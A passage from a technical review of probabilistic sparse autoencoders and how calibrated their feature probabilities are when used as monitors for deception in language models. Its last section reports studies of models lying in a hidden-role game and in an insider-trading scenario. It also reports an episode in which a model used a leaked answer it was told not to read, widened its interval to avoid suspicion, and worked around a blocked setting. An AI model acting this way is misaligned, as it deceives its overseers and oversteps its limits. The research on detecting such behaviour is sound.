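The results were much worse when the encoder learned its own variance and drew samples. Baker and Li trained SAEs with 2,048 features and k = 256 on a one-layer language model with 512 numbers per activation vector. The ordinary TopK SAE explained 90.0% of the variance, but the sampled version explained 32.9%, even with the KL term's weight, β, at 0.0001. Removing the KL term by setting β to zero raised this to 35.1%. That recovers 3.9% of the drop, so sampling accounts for the other 96.1%.

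This happens because the noise enters before TopK selects the features. In a trained TopK SAE without noise, the gap between the 256th and 257th highest scores was typically 0.0001, and it was below 0.0006 for 99% of tokens. The smallest noise the code allows has a standard deviation of 0.05, which is 80 to 540 times these gaps, so it reorders the features around the cutoff almost at random.

The noise also disrupted selection well beyond the cutoff. In one trained model with a noise level of 0.22, only 29% of the selected features were among the 256 with the highest means. Another 24% had a mean of zero, so they were selected only because of noise.

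Baker and Li measured how stable the selection was by running the same token through the encoder twice and computing the Jaccard index, the number of features selected in both passes divided by the number selected in at least one. Identical sets score 1, and two random sets of 256 features would score 0.067. Across noise levels, the TopK version scored between 0.075 and 0.29.

With this model, it would be nearly useless for a monitor to run the encoder many times and treat the share of passes in which TopK selects "deception" as an inclusion probability. At a noise level of 0.22, the Jaccard index is 0.109, which means that the two passes share about 50 of the 256 features each selects. A feature selected in one pass has about a 20% chance of being selected in the next, compared with 12.5% for a feature picked at random. These frequencies also depend on how much noise the model injects, which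 need not match the uncertainty caused by overlapping features.

### The JumpReLU version

Baker and Li also added noise to a JumpReLU SAE, in which scores don't compete with one another. They trained it to keep about 256 features active. The noise levels below are the values at the start of training:

| Noise level | TopK: variance explained | TopK: Jaccard | JumpReLU: L0 | JumpReLU: variance explained | JumpReLU: Jaccard |
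|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.61 | 25% | 0.08 | 122 | 34% | 0.26 |
| 0.22 | 47% | 0.11 | 331 | 63% | 0.55 |
| 0.14 | 61% | 0.17 | 268 | 71% | 0.72 |
| 0.05 | 75% | 0.29 | 270 | 78% | 0.71 |
| No noise | 90% | 1 | 270 | 92% | 1 |

JumpReLU's selection was much more stable, but under strong noise, training could not keep its sparsity at the target. At the highest noise level, scores fell below their thresholds faster than training could lower them, leaving only 122 features active. At a noise level of 0.22, the model overshot its sparsity target by 30%.

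Among the runs with an L0 between 240 and 320, the Jaccard index stayed between 0.71 and 0.72, while the explained variance rose from 68% to 78% as the noise fell. So unstable selection can't explain all of JumpReLU's loss of accuracy. JumpReLU's stability is more promising for a monitor than TopK's, but a consistently selected feature can still be the wrong one.

All of these results come from one small model, one layer, one dictionary size and one sparsity level. The sparsity level of 256 active features per token is also unusual, since SAEs for language models often have only dozens. With 256, the cutoff falls among weak features with nearly equal scores. A smaller k might widen the gap between scores at the cutoff, although the noise here was strong enough to displace highly ranked features too.

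Baker and Li suggest putting the randomness into the decision to switch a feature on, separately from its strength.

### Random gates

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic TopK Sparse Autoencoder for Interpreting the Activations of Large Language Models*, take this approach. They add a random gate to a TopK SAE, using the Binary Concrete distribution that Maddison, Mnih and Teh introduced in 2016. It is a smooth substitute for a coin toss:

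gate = sigmoid((ℓ + log u − log(1 − u)) / τ)

Here u is a random number drawn evenly between 0 and 1, ℓ is the log-odds that the gate is open, and τ is a setting called the temperature. The gate always lies between 0 and 1, and it exceeds 0.5 with probability sigmoid(ℓ) whatever the temperature. For a gate with a 25% chance of being open, ℓ is −1.1, and some draws of u give these values:

| u | Gate at τ = 0.5 | Gate at τ = 0.1 |
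|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.00002 |
| 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.99998 |

Lowering the temperature brings the gate closer to a real coin toss. A real toss would be hard to train because a slight change in ℓ usually leaves the result unchanged and occasionally flips it from 0 to 1. The smooth gate changes slightly whenever ℓ does, so its gradient can be used to adjust ℓ in the right direction.

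Random gates can also revive dead features. A feature that TopK never selects receives no training signal and can't improve, but a random gate occasionally lets it receive one. In experiments on GPT-2 and Qwen3, Li and colleagues' method kept more features alive than the baselines did and achieved consistently better trade-offs when few features were active.

They also criticise ordinary SAE strengths as uncalibrated and report that the strengths from their model are "more correlated with the confidence of feature presence". This would be useful for ranking tokens, but it doesn't establish calibration, because the correlation would be just as high if every strength were five times too low.

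The probability that a gate is open need not equal the inclusion probability either. For example, if a "deception" feature overlaps with no other, has a strength of 1 when active, and has a dot product of 0.8 with the vector, the squared error along its direction is 0.04 with the gate open and 0.64 with it closed. If the gate is open with probability q, the average error is 0.64 − 0.6q, which is lowest at q = 1. Adding a fixed cost for each active feature changes the slope and could make q = 0 the best value, but the best value would still not be between 0 and 1.

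With a base rate of 0.01 and a noise variance of 0.1, the correct inclusion probability is 0.17. A gate would reach that value only if the training objective also included the base rate, the noise variance and a reward for uncertainty. The KL term of a correctly specified probabilistic model provides that reward.

### Variance as a switch

*Sparse Autoencoders, Again?* (Lu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) addresses a weakness of variational autoencoders. When a latent variable isn't needed to reconstruct an input, filling it with standard normal noise minimizes the loss, because that makes its KL term zero. To keep the noise out of the reconstruction, the decoder gives that variable a weight of zero. But the zero weight also blocks the variable for every other input, so the network tends to use the same features for every token.

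Their model, VAEase, multiplies each sampled value by 1 − σᵢ before decoding it:

fᵢ = (1 − σᵢ)(μᵢ + σᵢεᵢ)

When a feature isn't needed, σᵢ is close to 1, so the result is close to zero and the decoder receives almost no noise from it. When the feature is needed, σᵢ is close to 0, and the value passes through nearly unchanged. The set of active features can now differ from token to token.

Lu and colleagues tested VAEase on about 2.1 million activation vectors from a Pythia language model, each with 512 entries. It had the lowest reconstruction error and used the fewest features:

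| Method | Reconstruction error | Average active features |
|---|---|---|
| VAEase | 39.5 | 22.5 |
| TopK SAE | 45.1 | 30.0 |
| SAE with the ordinary penalty | 46.2 | 38.2 |
| Variational autoencoder | 48.0 | 87.9 |

They didn't try to interpret the features, so these results don't show whether any of them match concepts a monitor could use.

σᵢ measures how uncertain the encoder is about a feature's value, so 1 − σᵢ is not the probability that the feature is active, even though it is near 1 for active features and near 0 for inactive ones. A feature that is equally likely to be 0 or 1 has a standard deviation of 0.5. So does a feature that is certainly active, with a strength of 2 ± 0.5. Their inclusion probabilities are 0.5 and 1, but 1 − σᵢ is 0.5 for both. A spike-and-slab model avoids this confusion by using separate parameters for the probability that a feature is active and the spread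 of its strength when it is.

In theory, VAEase also leaves little uncertainty about which features are active. Lu and colleagues proved that, in the best solution, each σᵢ approaches either 0 or 1 as the decoder's noise goes to zero. To count active features in practice, they choose the cutoff that best separates the two groups. VAEase therefore doesn't output a probability that could be calibrated.

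### Inference as natural gradient flow

BeFOND outputs a probability for every feature. Vafaii, Rao and colleagues built it as a sparse coding model without an encoder (*Inference and Learning in Sparse Autoencoders as Natural Gradient Flow*, 2026). Each feature is either on or off, and a feature that is on adds its whole direction dᵢ to the vector, so its strength is always the length of dᵢ.

For each activation vector, BeFOND starts every feature at its base rate and repeatedly adjusts the log-odds uᵢ that it is active. If the noise variance σ² is equal in all directions, the rate of change is:

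(dᵢ·x − ½dᵢ·dᵢ)/σ² − Σ (dᵢ·dⱼ/σ²)qⱼ − β(uᵢ − prior log-odds)

The first term is the evidence for feature i from the vector. The sum, in which qⱼ is the current probability of feature j, subtracts what all the other features already explain, which produces explaining away. The last term pulls the log-odds back towards the prior. If β is 1 and the prior stays fixed, a feature's probability stops changing when its log-odds equal the prior log-odds plus the evidence minus the overlap. The factorised approximation for "deception" and "fiction" has the same condition.

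The natural gradient determines how fast each feature's log-odds change. Ordinary gradient descent measures a step by the change in log-odds, but equal changes in log-odds can have very different effects on the probability. Raising the log-odds from 0 to 1 increases the probability from 0.50 to 0.73, while raising them from −7 to −6 only increases it from 0.0009 to 0.0025. An ordinary gradient step on the log-odds also contains a factor of q(1 − q), where q is the feature's probability. At a probability of 0.001, this makes the log-odds move about a thousand times more slowly than if the step depended on the evidence alone. The natural gradient cancels this factor by measuring a step by how much it changes the distribution.

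Vafaii and colleagues apply the same idea to learning the dictionary. A feature that is active on one token in a thousand normally contributes to only a thousandth of the average update to its direction. They prove that the natural gradient removes this disadvantage, assuming that the inferred probabilities stay fixed during the update and that the prior matches how often features are active and occur together. This could help with learning safety features, which are likely to be rare.

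### What a one-pass encoder can't compute

Vafaii and colleagues also proved a limit on encoders that score each feature with one fixed pattern, as ReLU and JumpReLU encoders do. If a feature's direction partly overlaps with another feature's, no function of the first feature's score gives its exact inclusion probability for every vector. This theorem concerns probabilities with noise, unlike the earlier one by O'Neill and colleagues, which concerned exact strengths without noise.

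In the dictionary with "deception" and "fiction", for example, the probability of "deception" changes with a vector's dot product with "deception". It also changes with the dot product with "fiction", but only when it is uncertain from the vector whether "fiction" is active, so a single fixed pattern can't match both the certain and uncertain cases.

For instance, the vectors (0.9, 0.3) and (0.9, −0.6) have the same dot product with "deception", so any rule that uses only this dot product must give both the same answer. But with base rates of 0.01 for "deception" and 0.1 for "fiction", the inclusion probability of "deception" is 0.07 for the first vector and 0.35 for the second.

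The theorem doesn't rule out calibration, however. If the two vectors were equally common and no others had that dot product, assigning 0.21 to both would be perfectly calibrated, though less informative than giving the exact probabilities. A developer with enough labelled data could therefore convert an ordinary SAE's scores into calibrated probabilities, but these would miss some of the explaining away.

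To compare the approaches, Vafaii and colleagues used an example in which rain and a sprinkler both wet a lawn, but only rain wets the roof. Each has a base rate of 0.1. They calculated the exact probabilities, BeFOND's answers with a fixed prior, and the answers of the best one-pattern encoder they could fit. In both cases below, the lawn is equally wet:

| Method | Rain, roof half wet | Sprinkler, roof half wet | Rain, roof wet | Sprinkler, roof wet |
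|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.961 | 0.033 |
| BeFOND, fixed prior | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.974 | 0.020 |
| One-pattern encoder | 0.22 | 0.14 | 0.958 | 0.064 |

A half-wet roof is equally likely with and without rain, so rain and the sprinkler should get the same probability. BeFOND gives them equal probabilities, unlike the one-pattern encoder. Averaged over all possible observations, BeFOND's divergence from the exact answer was 0.009, versus 0.022 for the encoder.

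This example is relatively easy for BeFOND. For two features, a single best answer is guaranteed only when the overlap term dᵢ·dⱼ/σ² is less than 4, and here it is 3.6. For "deception" and "fiction" it is 8, so the guarantee doesn't apply. Vafaii and colleagues note that stronger overlap can produce several competing answers.

### Results on Gemma

Vafaii and colleagues trained BeFOND on activation vectors from Gemma-2-2B, with dictionaries of up to 524,288 features. One test selected a single feature for each of 113 text-classification tasks and trained a simple classifier on it, which resembles a monitor that relies on one feature. Another test, RAVEL, measures whether changing a feature alters one attribute of an entity and leaves its other attributes alone. With the largest dictionaries, the scores were:

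| Method | Training tokens | Single-feature accuracy | RAVEL score |
|---|---|---|---|
| BeFOND | 50 million | 78.9% | 0.827 |
| Best SAE with the same training data | 50 million | 77.4% | 0.748 |
| JumpReLU SAE released by Google | 8 billion | 77.4% | 0.756 |

The best SAE in the second row is a different design for each test. The differences in accuracy were smaller when the classifier could use five features.

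Using probabilities can't alone explain the gains. Another iterative model in the comparison used approximate probabilities but learned its dictionary with a conventional optimiser, and it reached only 75.1% accuracy and a RAVEL score of 0.685. Much of BeFOND's advantage over that model may come from how it learns the dictionary, which would fit the evidence from Barin-Pacela and colleagues that the dictionary is often the main problem.

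BeFOND took 12 to 14 times as long to train as a comparable SAE on the same data. On Gemma, it takes ten inference steps per vector, and each step multiplies by the dictionary twice, so a monitor using it would need about 20 times the computation of a single SAE encoder pass.

Neither test measures calibration, because the classifier in the first test learns its own weight for the feature and the second test measures the effect of an intervention. In separate tests on artificial data with known features, Vafaii and colleagues count a feature as active if its probability is above 0.5, so replacing a probability of 0.6 with 0.999 would not change the result.

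### Why BeFOND's probabilities are likely to be too extreme

The equation above describes a fixed prior, but the implementation uses a rolling one, in which the probabilities after each step become the prior for the next. This makes sense if each step brings a new observation of the same scene. BeFOND, however, processes the same activation vector at every step, so it counts the same evidence repeatedly. It resets the prior when it moves on to another vector. Vafaii and colleagues acknowledge that repeating an observation adds no new measurement and that the result differs from ordinary Bayesian updating.

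For the isolated "deception" feature with a dot product of 0.8, the prior log-odds are −4.6 and the evidence is 3, so the correct probability is 0.17. But with β at 1 and full-sized steps, ten steps add the evidence ten times. This raises the log-odds to 25.4 and brings the probability to within about one part in 100 billion of 1.

Overlapping features make the problem worse. For the vector (0.9, 0.3), the exact probability of "deception" is 0.07, but ten rolling steps reduce it to about 2 × 10⁻¹⁶, which no sensible alarm threshold could distinguish from zero. This happens because "fiction" becomes more probable in the first steps and then lowers the probability of "deception" in every later step.

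The rolling rule might be better suited to consecutive tokens, because each token brings new evidence and a feature that was active on the last token may well still be active. A monitor could use the probabilities from one token as part of the prior for the next, which would address the dependence between tokens that ordinary SAEs don't model. The monitor would also have to allow for features switching on and off, since BeFOND's rule assumes that they persist.

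Holding the prior fixed would stop the repeated counting but leave the factorised approximation, which by itself made "deception" far too improbable in the two-feature example. The weight β must also equal 1 to match Bayes' rule, but the main run on artificial data used 1.6. With a fixed prior, β = 1.6 would weaken the evidence for the isolated feature and lower its probability from 0.17 to 0.06.

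BeFOND also has no slab, so it can't represent a concept that is present more strongly than usual. Suppose "deception" is active at twice its normal strength and "fiction" is absent, so the vector is (2, 0). If the model assumes every active feature has strength 1, "deception" accounts for only half of this vector. Turning on "fiction" as well improves the fit, so "fiction" gets a probability of 0.71 even with exact inference. If strengths can vary around 1 with a standard deviation of 0.5, that probability falls to 0.09.

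### Combining the spike and the slab

None of these models has a full spike-and-slab posterior, which would give each feature a probability of being inactive (the spike) and a distribution over its strength when active (the slab). BeFOND has only the spike, while the variational SAE and VAEase have only a distribution over strengths. Li and colleagues add random gates, but their reported results don't establish calibrated inclusion probabilities. Baker and Li mention a spike-and-slab prior only as future work.

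The mathematics for such an SAE is not much harder than for the existing models. For each feature, the encoder would output a probability qᵢ that it is active, along with a mean mᵢ and variance tᵢ for its strength if it is. With directions of length 1, the average squared error over all the possible strengths would be:

‖x − Σ qᵢmᵢdᵢ‖² + Σ [qᵢ(mᵢ² + tᵢ) − qᵢ²mᵢ²]

The first part is the error of the average reconstruction, and the second adds up the variances of the strengths. Because the decoder is linear, this formula is exact, so training doesn't need random samples and would avoid the noise that disrupted Baker and Li's TopK selection. BeFOND uses the same shortcut for features that are only on or off.

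The training objective would be this error divided by 2σ², plus a KL term for each feature and the usual term for estimating σ². With πᵢ as the base rate, the KL term is:

qᵢ log(qᵢ/πᵢ) + (1 − qᵢ) log((1 − qᵢ)/(1 − πᵢ)) + qᵢKᵢ

Kᵢ is the divergence between the encoder's distribution of strengths and the slab. It is weighted by qᵢ because the strength matters only if the feature is active. The first two terms favor intermediate probabilities when the evidence is weak. With them, the isolated feature with a dot product of 0.8 would get its correct probability of 0.17, if its strength is fixed at 1 and σ² and πᵢ are right.

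This design would still treat features as independent once the vector is known, so it could be overconfident about overlapping concepts. A one-pass encoder would also be subject to the limit that Vafaii and colleagues proved. BeFOND's repeated updates with a fixed prior would avoid that limit. SuSiE's method of spreading one effect over several candidates could represent "deception or fiction, but not both".

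## Detection accuracy when the true features are known

Nobody can check a feature's calibration inside a real language model, because nobody knows when the feature is truly active. With artificial vectors, like those used to test the amortisation gap, researchers know which features are active in each vector and can score each of an SAE's features separately.

Indirect tests can give badly wrong results when there are no known true features to check them against. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) tried several standard SAE tests on artificial data and included a perfect SAE built from the true features. The perfect SAE ranked below 11 of the 35 trained ones on a test of how well an SAE can remove a misleading association from a classifier.

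### How SynthSAEBench makes its data

The nearest substitute for a language model with known features is *SynthSAEBench*, by David Chanin and Adrià Garriga-Alonso. Its standard data set has 16,384 features in vectors of 768 numbers, the same length as GPT-2's. Each vector stands for one token, and the program makes it in five steps:

1. Draw a number for every feature from a normal distribution, with slight correlations between features.
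2. Switch on each feature whose number exceeds its threshold. A feature that should be on 1% of the time has a threshold of 2.33.
3. Draw a strength for each active feature from a normal distribution, and replace negative strengths with zero. The average strength is between 4 and 5.
4. Apply the hierarchy. A "dog" feature goes off if "animal" is off, only one child of each parent can stay on, and a child's strength rises and falls with its parent's.
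5. Multiply each direction by its strength, add up the results, and add a constant vector.

About 34 features are active per vector. The most common is on about 40% of the time and the rarest about 0.05%. The hierarchy covers 10,880 of the features, in 128 family trees. It creates much stronger dependence than the first step, which typically produces correlations of only about ±0.05.

This recipe is close to the spike-and-slab model, with a few differences:

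| | Spike-and-slab model | SynthSAEBench |
|---|---|---|
| Switches | Independent | Weakly correlated, with parents and mutually exclusive children |
| Strengths | Normal | Normal, but never negative, and scaled by the parent's strength |
| Noise | Normal, equal in all directions | None |

The missing noise matters less than it seems because the recommended SAE leaves out 12,288 of the true features, and these act as noise, much like the small effects that sparse genetic models omit. The SAE has only 4,096 features because real SAEs probably also have fewer features than their language models have concepts.

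The data are easier than a language model's in one respect. The feature directions are random, so related features such as "dog" and "animal" are no more alike than any other pair. The cosine similarity between a feature and its closest neighbour averages about 0.15, compared with 0.8 between "deception" and "fiction" in the earlier example.

### Each feature as a classifier

To score an SAE, *SynthSAEBench* pairs each of its features with the true feature whose direction is closest, then checks how often the two are on together. The main score is F1, which is high only if precision and recall both are:

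F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The monitor described earlier, with a precision of 29% and a recall of 80%, has an F1 of 0.42.

The best of the five SAE designs in the original tests, the Matryoshka SAE, reached an average F1 of about 0.88. If precision and recall were equal, a feature with that score would miss about 12% of the true activations, and about 12% of its own activations would be false. The Matryoshka SAE trains nested groups of features (here the first 128, 512, 2,048 and all 4,096) so that each group rebuilds the vector on its own. This pushes common, general concepts into the smallest group, which has to rebuild the vector without the more specific features.

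Dense probes scored 0.974 on the 4,096 most common features. They had labels for every vector and a threshold for each feature chosen to maximise F1. The SAE features had neither, so some of the gap could come from badly placed thresholds.

Chanin found evidence that the activation strengths of SAE features hold more information than their on/off states. Small classifiers that combined up to 16 SAE features detected single true features with over 99% accuracy for almost every trained SAE. But half of the vectors in those tests contained the target feature. If a classifier is wrong 1% of the time both with and without the feature, and only 0.5% of vectors contain it, the classifier's precision is 33%.

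### Precision, recall and L0

Raising L0 increases recall but lowers precision, partly because an SAE can switch on more features than are truly active. If 34 true features are active and an SAE switches on 45, each tracking a different true feature, at least 11 must be wrong, so its overall precision can't exceed 76%.

Chanin trained five SAE designs at seven L0 settings from 15 to 45. For four of the designs, F1 fell steadily as L0 rose. The fifth, the Matryoshka SAE, had its highest F1 at an L0 of about 25 to 30.

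A developer who sets L0 therefore also sets the balance between missed and false activations for thousands of features at once. This is awkward for a monitor, because missing a sign of deception may do far more harm than a false alarm, while for other features a false alarm may be worse. With inclusion probabilities, the developer could choose the alarm threshold for "deception" after training without changing the thresholds for other features.

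### Matching pursuit

O'Neill and colleagues proved that a one-pass encoder must fail on some vectors, so a stronger encoder ought to detect features better. In the matching-pursuit SAE, it did the opposite. This design has no separate encoder and picks features one at a time:

1. Find the feature whose direction has the largest dot product with the vector.
2. Switch it on with that strength, and subtract its contribution.
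3. Repeat with the remainder until k features are on.

Matching pursuit reconstructed the vectors more accurately than any other design in *SynthSAEBench*, but its F1 scores were poor and its directions were further from the true ones. The Matryoshka SAE was the best at detecting features but reconstructed the vectors poorly. A developer who chose between the two by reconstruction error would pick the worse detector.

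To find the cause, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso shortened the vectors from 1,536 numbers to as few as 256, which makes the true features overlap more. The other designs rebuilt the shorter vectors less accurately, but matching pursuit rebuilt them more accurately even as its F1 and its match to the true directions fell.

Their explanation is overfitting. Once matching pursuit has subtracted the obvious features, the remainder is mostly interference and traces of features that the dictionary lacks. Some direction will fit that remainder by chance, so the method activates it, and training then adjusts the directions to fit such remainders better.

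Lower reconstruction error is not evidence of better detection for any slower inference method, including FISTA and BeFOND. Slow inference is not necessarily harmful in itself, since FISTA did well when Barin-Pacela and colleagues gave it the true dictionary. Matching pursuit has to learn its dictionary as it goes, ignores base rates, and always uses all k picks.

A spike-and-slab model has some protection against false detections because it accounts for the noise and each extra feature's base rate. Suppose "fiction" is on, and the remainder after subtracting it has a dot product of 0.6 with "deception". Matching pursuit switches "deception" on if it has a pick left and no other feature fits better. With a base rate of 0.01, a strength of 1 and a noise variance of 0.1, the spike-and-slab model gives "deception" a probability of 0.03.

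But that protection depends on the noise variance. With a variance of 0.01 instead of 0.1, the probability is 0.995. If a model estimated the noise from its own reconstruction error, its estimate would fall as its dictionary overfit, and its probabilities would become more extreme while its features became less accurate.

### A little more inference

Later SAEs match the dense probes on this data set. *Letting Claude do Autonomous Research to Improve SAEs*, by one of the benchmark's creators, describes how the AI model Claude, with occasional hints, raised the best F1 from 0.88 to 0.97.

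One of Claude's changes added one extra round of inference. The encoder picks its features as usual, scores what they leave unexplained, adds 0.3 times those scores to the original ones, and picks again. Using more than three rounds tended to cause the same problem as matching pursuit: reconstruction improved, but the features no longer tracked the true ones. A reader of the post reported an F1 of 0.989 with a different refinement, which switches off any active feature that contributes nothing useful to the reconstructed vector.

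Some of these gains may be specific to the data set, since Claude tried many ideas and kept whatever scored well on it. On language models, the extra round seemed to break the SAE at a weight of 0.3, and at lower weights its effect was hard to tell from noise.

The improved SAE's directions were still only roughly right, with an average cosine similarity of 0.84 to the true ones. Even a decoder trained on the true feature strengths reached only about 0.87, because 4,096 directions have to represent 16,384 features. An SAE can still detect features well because its encoder learns separate patterns for detection. A spike-and-slab model calculates its probabilities from the decoder's directions, so errors in them could reduce its detection accuracy more than an SAE's.

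### When L0 is too low

*Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) showed that setting L0 as low as possible damages the dictionary, although the F1 results might suggest doing so. With too few active features, an SAE does better by mixing concepts that occur together.

Their proof includes an example with two concepts at right angles, which we can call "persuasion" and "deception". Persuasion occurs alone on 40% of tokens and with deception on another 40%, always at strength 1, and the SAE may switch on only one feature per token. With the correct directions, it loses one concept whenever both are present, for an average squared error of 0.4. Tilting the "persuasion" direction towards "deception", in the proportion 6 to 4, cuts the error to 0.154. The tilted feature then wins on every token with persuasion, honest or not, and the "deception" feature never switches on. (Changing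 the "deception" direction to the sum of both concepts would do better still, and it too would be a mixture.)

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso made data with five features, of which two were active on average, and initialized an SAE with the true feature directions. Training with an L0 of 1.8 instead of 2 moved the SAE away from those directions. Its directions for four of the features gained a component of the fifth, which was positive when the fifth tended to occur with the other four and negative when it tended not to.

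Either kind of mixing would mislead a monitor. Suppose the learned "deception" direction contains −0.2 of "poetry" and 0.98 of the true deception direction. A token with deception at strength 1 and poetry at strength 3 has a dot product of 0.98 − 0.6 = 0.38 with the learned direction, so the poetry cancels most of the deception signal. If the poetry component were +0.2, poetry alone at strength 3 would score 0.6 and might raise a false alarm.

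In a larger test with 50 features, 11 of them active on average, an L0 of 5 corrupted every direction, while an L0 of 18 left many intact. The corrupted SAE had a squared error of 2.73, compared with 4.88 for an SAE with the true directions and the same L0. Raising L0 from 2 to the correct value during training didn't fully repair the damage, but starting at 20 and lowering it to the correct value did no harm.

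In Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B, where the true number of active features is unknown, small classifiers built on SAE features performed best at an L0 of around 200. A measure of how much the SAE's directions overlap also rose sharply below that point. Most public SAEs that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso surveyed have an L0 below 100. This evidence is indirect, but if it is right, many existing monitors rely on mixed features.

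A spike-and-slab model could remove the need to set L0 by hand, because it estimates each feature's base rate from the data and the expected L0 is the sum of those rates. But inference would be harder with 200 active features, especially for the truncated approximation.

### A calibration test

*SynthSAEBench* scores features as on or off, but its data would also allow a direct test of inclusion probabilities:

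1. Fit the method on one batch of vectors, including its base rates, strengths and noise variance.
2. On a second batch, pair each learned feature with the true feature closest to it in direction.
3. On a third batch, record the stated probability for each feature and whether its true partner was active.
4. Compare the stated probabilities with the true firing rates in a reliability diagram, using bins that are narrow near 0 and 1, with boundaries such as 0.001, 0.01, 0.1, 0.5, 0.9 and 0.99.

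The program makes about 300,000 vectors per second on one graphics processor, so the amount of data would not be a limit. A million vectors take a few seconds to make and contain roughly 500 activations of even the rarest feature.

Running the test with three dictionaries would help locate the source of any error. With all 16,384 true directions, any error must come from the inference or the prior. Using only the 4,096 most common true directions adds missing features as a possible source, and using a learned dictionary adds wrong directions.

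The test also needs a baseline that takes little compute, such as an ordinary SAE whose scores a developer has converted to probabilities using labelled vectors. If a spike-and-slab model's Brier score is no better than this baseline's, its extra computation gains little. The benchmark's dense probes would need the same conversion, because their training gave extra weight to active cases. If that weighting gives active and inactive cases equal total weight, an output of 0.5 for a feature with a 1% base rate means the feature has about a 1% chance of being active.

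An overall average could hide failures on the features that matter most to a monitor, so the comparison should be repeated for separate groups:

- **Rare features.** Common features supply most of the high probabilities, so rare ones need their own bins.
- **Correlated features.** Two children of the same parent are never on together, so the probability that at least one is on should equal the sum of their separate probabilities. A method that treats features as independent will get this wrong. The test should also include pairs with similar directions, which the standard data lack.
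- **Weak features.** *SynthSAEBench* found that F1 fell when strengths varied more, because a weak activation looks like interference. The standard averages of 4 to 5 are too uniform to test this.

The groups must not depend on which features are actually active in each vector. If we select only vectors in which "deception" is active but weak, it is active in all of them, so even exact probabilities would look too low. Grouping features by their *average* strength avoids this problem.

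The last part of the test changes how often features occur, since a monitor will run on text unlike its training data. Chanin used versions of the benchmark with every firing rate halved or raised by 50%, and trained new SAEs on each. A calibration test would instead keep the old dictionary and base rates and change only the data. For a rare feature that overlaps with no other, halving its rate halves the correct odds that it is active, so a stated probability of 0.5 should become 0.33 and one of 0.9 should become 0.82.

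Features' activation rates can also change while L0, the average number of active features, stays the same. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses two artificial data sets, each with 3,200 features and about 20 active at a time. In one, every feature is active 0.625% of the time, and in the other the rates range from 0.0003% to 6.3%. If a method assumed equal rates but a feature was a hundred times rarer, a stated probability of 0.5 that the feature is active should be about 0.01, and checking L0 would not reveal the error.

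No published study appears to have run such a test on inclusion probabilities for SAE features. The closest work, *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025), aims to limit the share of false discoveries when researchers select the features relevant to a task. That could help a developer decide which features a monitor should read, but it doesn't give the probability that one of them is active on a particular token.

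## Deception detectors built on dictionary features

Artificial vectors come with a list of their active features. For a real language model, researchers can only check whether the features track its behaviour, such as whether an answer was a lie. They have tested single features labelled "deception" and classifiers that use all 131,072 features in a dictionary.

### Single features labelled for deception

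To get models to lie, *The Secret Agenda* (DeLeeuw, Sharma et al., 2025) adapted a party game in which players hide which side they are on. The prompt tells the model that it is secretly the Fascist Leader and will win if the other players elect it president. It then gives a transcript that ends in round six, when the others demand to know whether the model is a Fascist or a Liberal. The rules forbid lying, but nothing enforces them. All 38 models in the study lied at least once.

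DeLeeuw and colleagues then examined lies like these with Gemma Scope, a public set of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models. Four features had automatic labels that matched the behaviour: "deception and betrayal", "deception and manipulation", "falsehoods in political speech" and "misinformation in news contexts". All four were inactive in most of the lies. Only a fifth feature, for secrecy in interactions, activated reliably. The four were also inactive on selected replies in which a simulated stockbroker hides insider trading from its managers.

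The study is small, with between 2 and 30 games per model, and it describes the activations without giving firing rates. GPT-4 wrote the stockbroker's replies, so in those cases Gemma was reading a lie rather than telling one. We would also need to know how often the secrecy feature fires for honest players, since everyone in this game has a role to hide.

Larger groups of features gave a clearer signal. DeLeeuw and colleagues gave a 70-billion-parameter Llama model 149 prompts that invited insider trading. Average feature strengths separated the replies that made the trade from those that refused. This was true both in an SAE for a model of that size and in one for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Only the smaller model's SAE had labels, and its features that differed most between the two kinds of reply included "securities market regulation" and "trade execution code patterns". These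 features may show only that a trade was taking place.

Features for concealment sometimes fire during a real cover-up. In its system card for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026), Anthropic examined an episode in which an earlier version of the model came across the answer to its task in records it had been told not to read. The model submitted the leaked figure and widened the confidence interval around it to avoid looking suspicious. SAE features for strategic manipulation and avoiding suspicion were active as it did so. No worrying features were active during the search that exposed the answer, which suggests that the model found it by accident.

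In another episode, secrecy features fired while the model wrote a workaround for a blocked setting. A second interpretability tool, which describes activations in words, indicated that the model considered the workaround legitimate. Anthropic already knew these transcripts were problematic when it examined them, so we can't use them to estimate how often the features would miss a cover-up or fire without one.

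### Classifiers that combine many features

A detector can use more than one feature. In *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, Cundy and Gleave (2025) compared two lie detectors for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Their data set, DolusChat, contains a truthful and a deceptive answer to each of about 65,000 questions.

The dense probe was a logistic regression on the activation vector at the last token of the answer. The other detector was also a logistic regression, but it used 1,598 SAE features found by searching feature descriptions for words such as "lie" and "deceit". Its inputs were each feature's maximum, minimum and average over the answer.

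The dense probe had an AUROC of 0.993, compared with 0.903 for the SAE detector. A random lie therefore scored below a random truthful answer in 0.7% of pairs for the dense probe and 9.7% for the SAE detector, about 14 times as often. The dense probe also did much better when both had only 300 labelled examples, even though a preselected set of relevant features might have helped with so little data.

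This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the dictionary. The SAE detector had 4,794 inputs but only 3,250 labelled examples, so it could easily overfit. It also excluded features whose descriptions didn't mention deceit, however well they tracked lying.

Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026), in *Beyond Liars' Bench*, made a closer comparison using Gemma-2-27B. They trained the same types of probe on the activation vectors from one layer and on the strengths of all 131,072 SAE features for that layer. They trained on 1,000 DolusChat examples but tested on four different kinds of lie. The table gives the AUROC of logistic regression. For the last two columns, they trained a probe on half of each test set and scored it on the other half, using the model's activations after a follow-up question about whether its last answer was deceptive.

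| What the model lies about | Dense | SAE | Dense, trained on the same kind of lie | SAE, trained on the same kind of lie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Itself, such as whether it is human | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Whether it knows the user's gender | 0.51 | 0.46 | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| The answer to a hazardous question | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| Whether it has hazardous knowledge | 0.35 | 0.31 | 0.79 | 0.76 |

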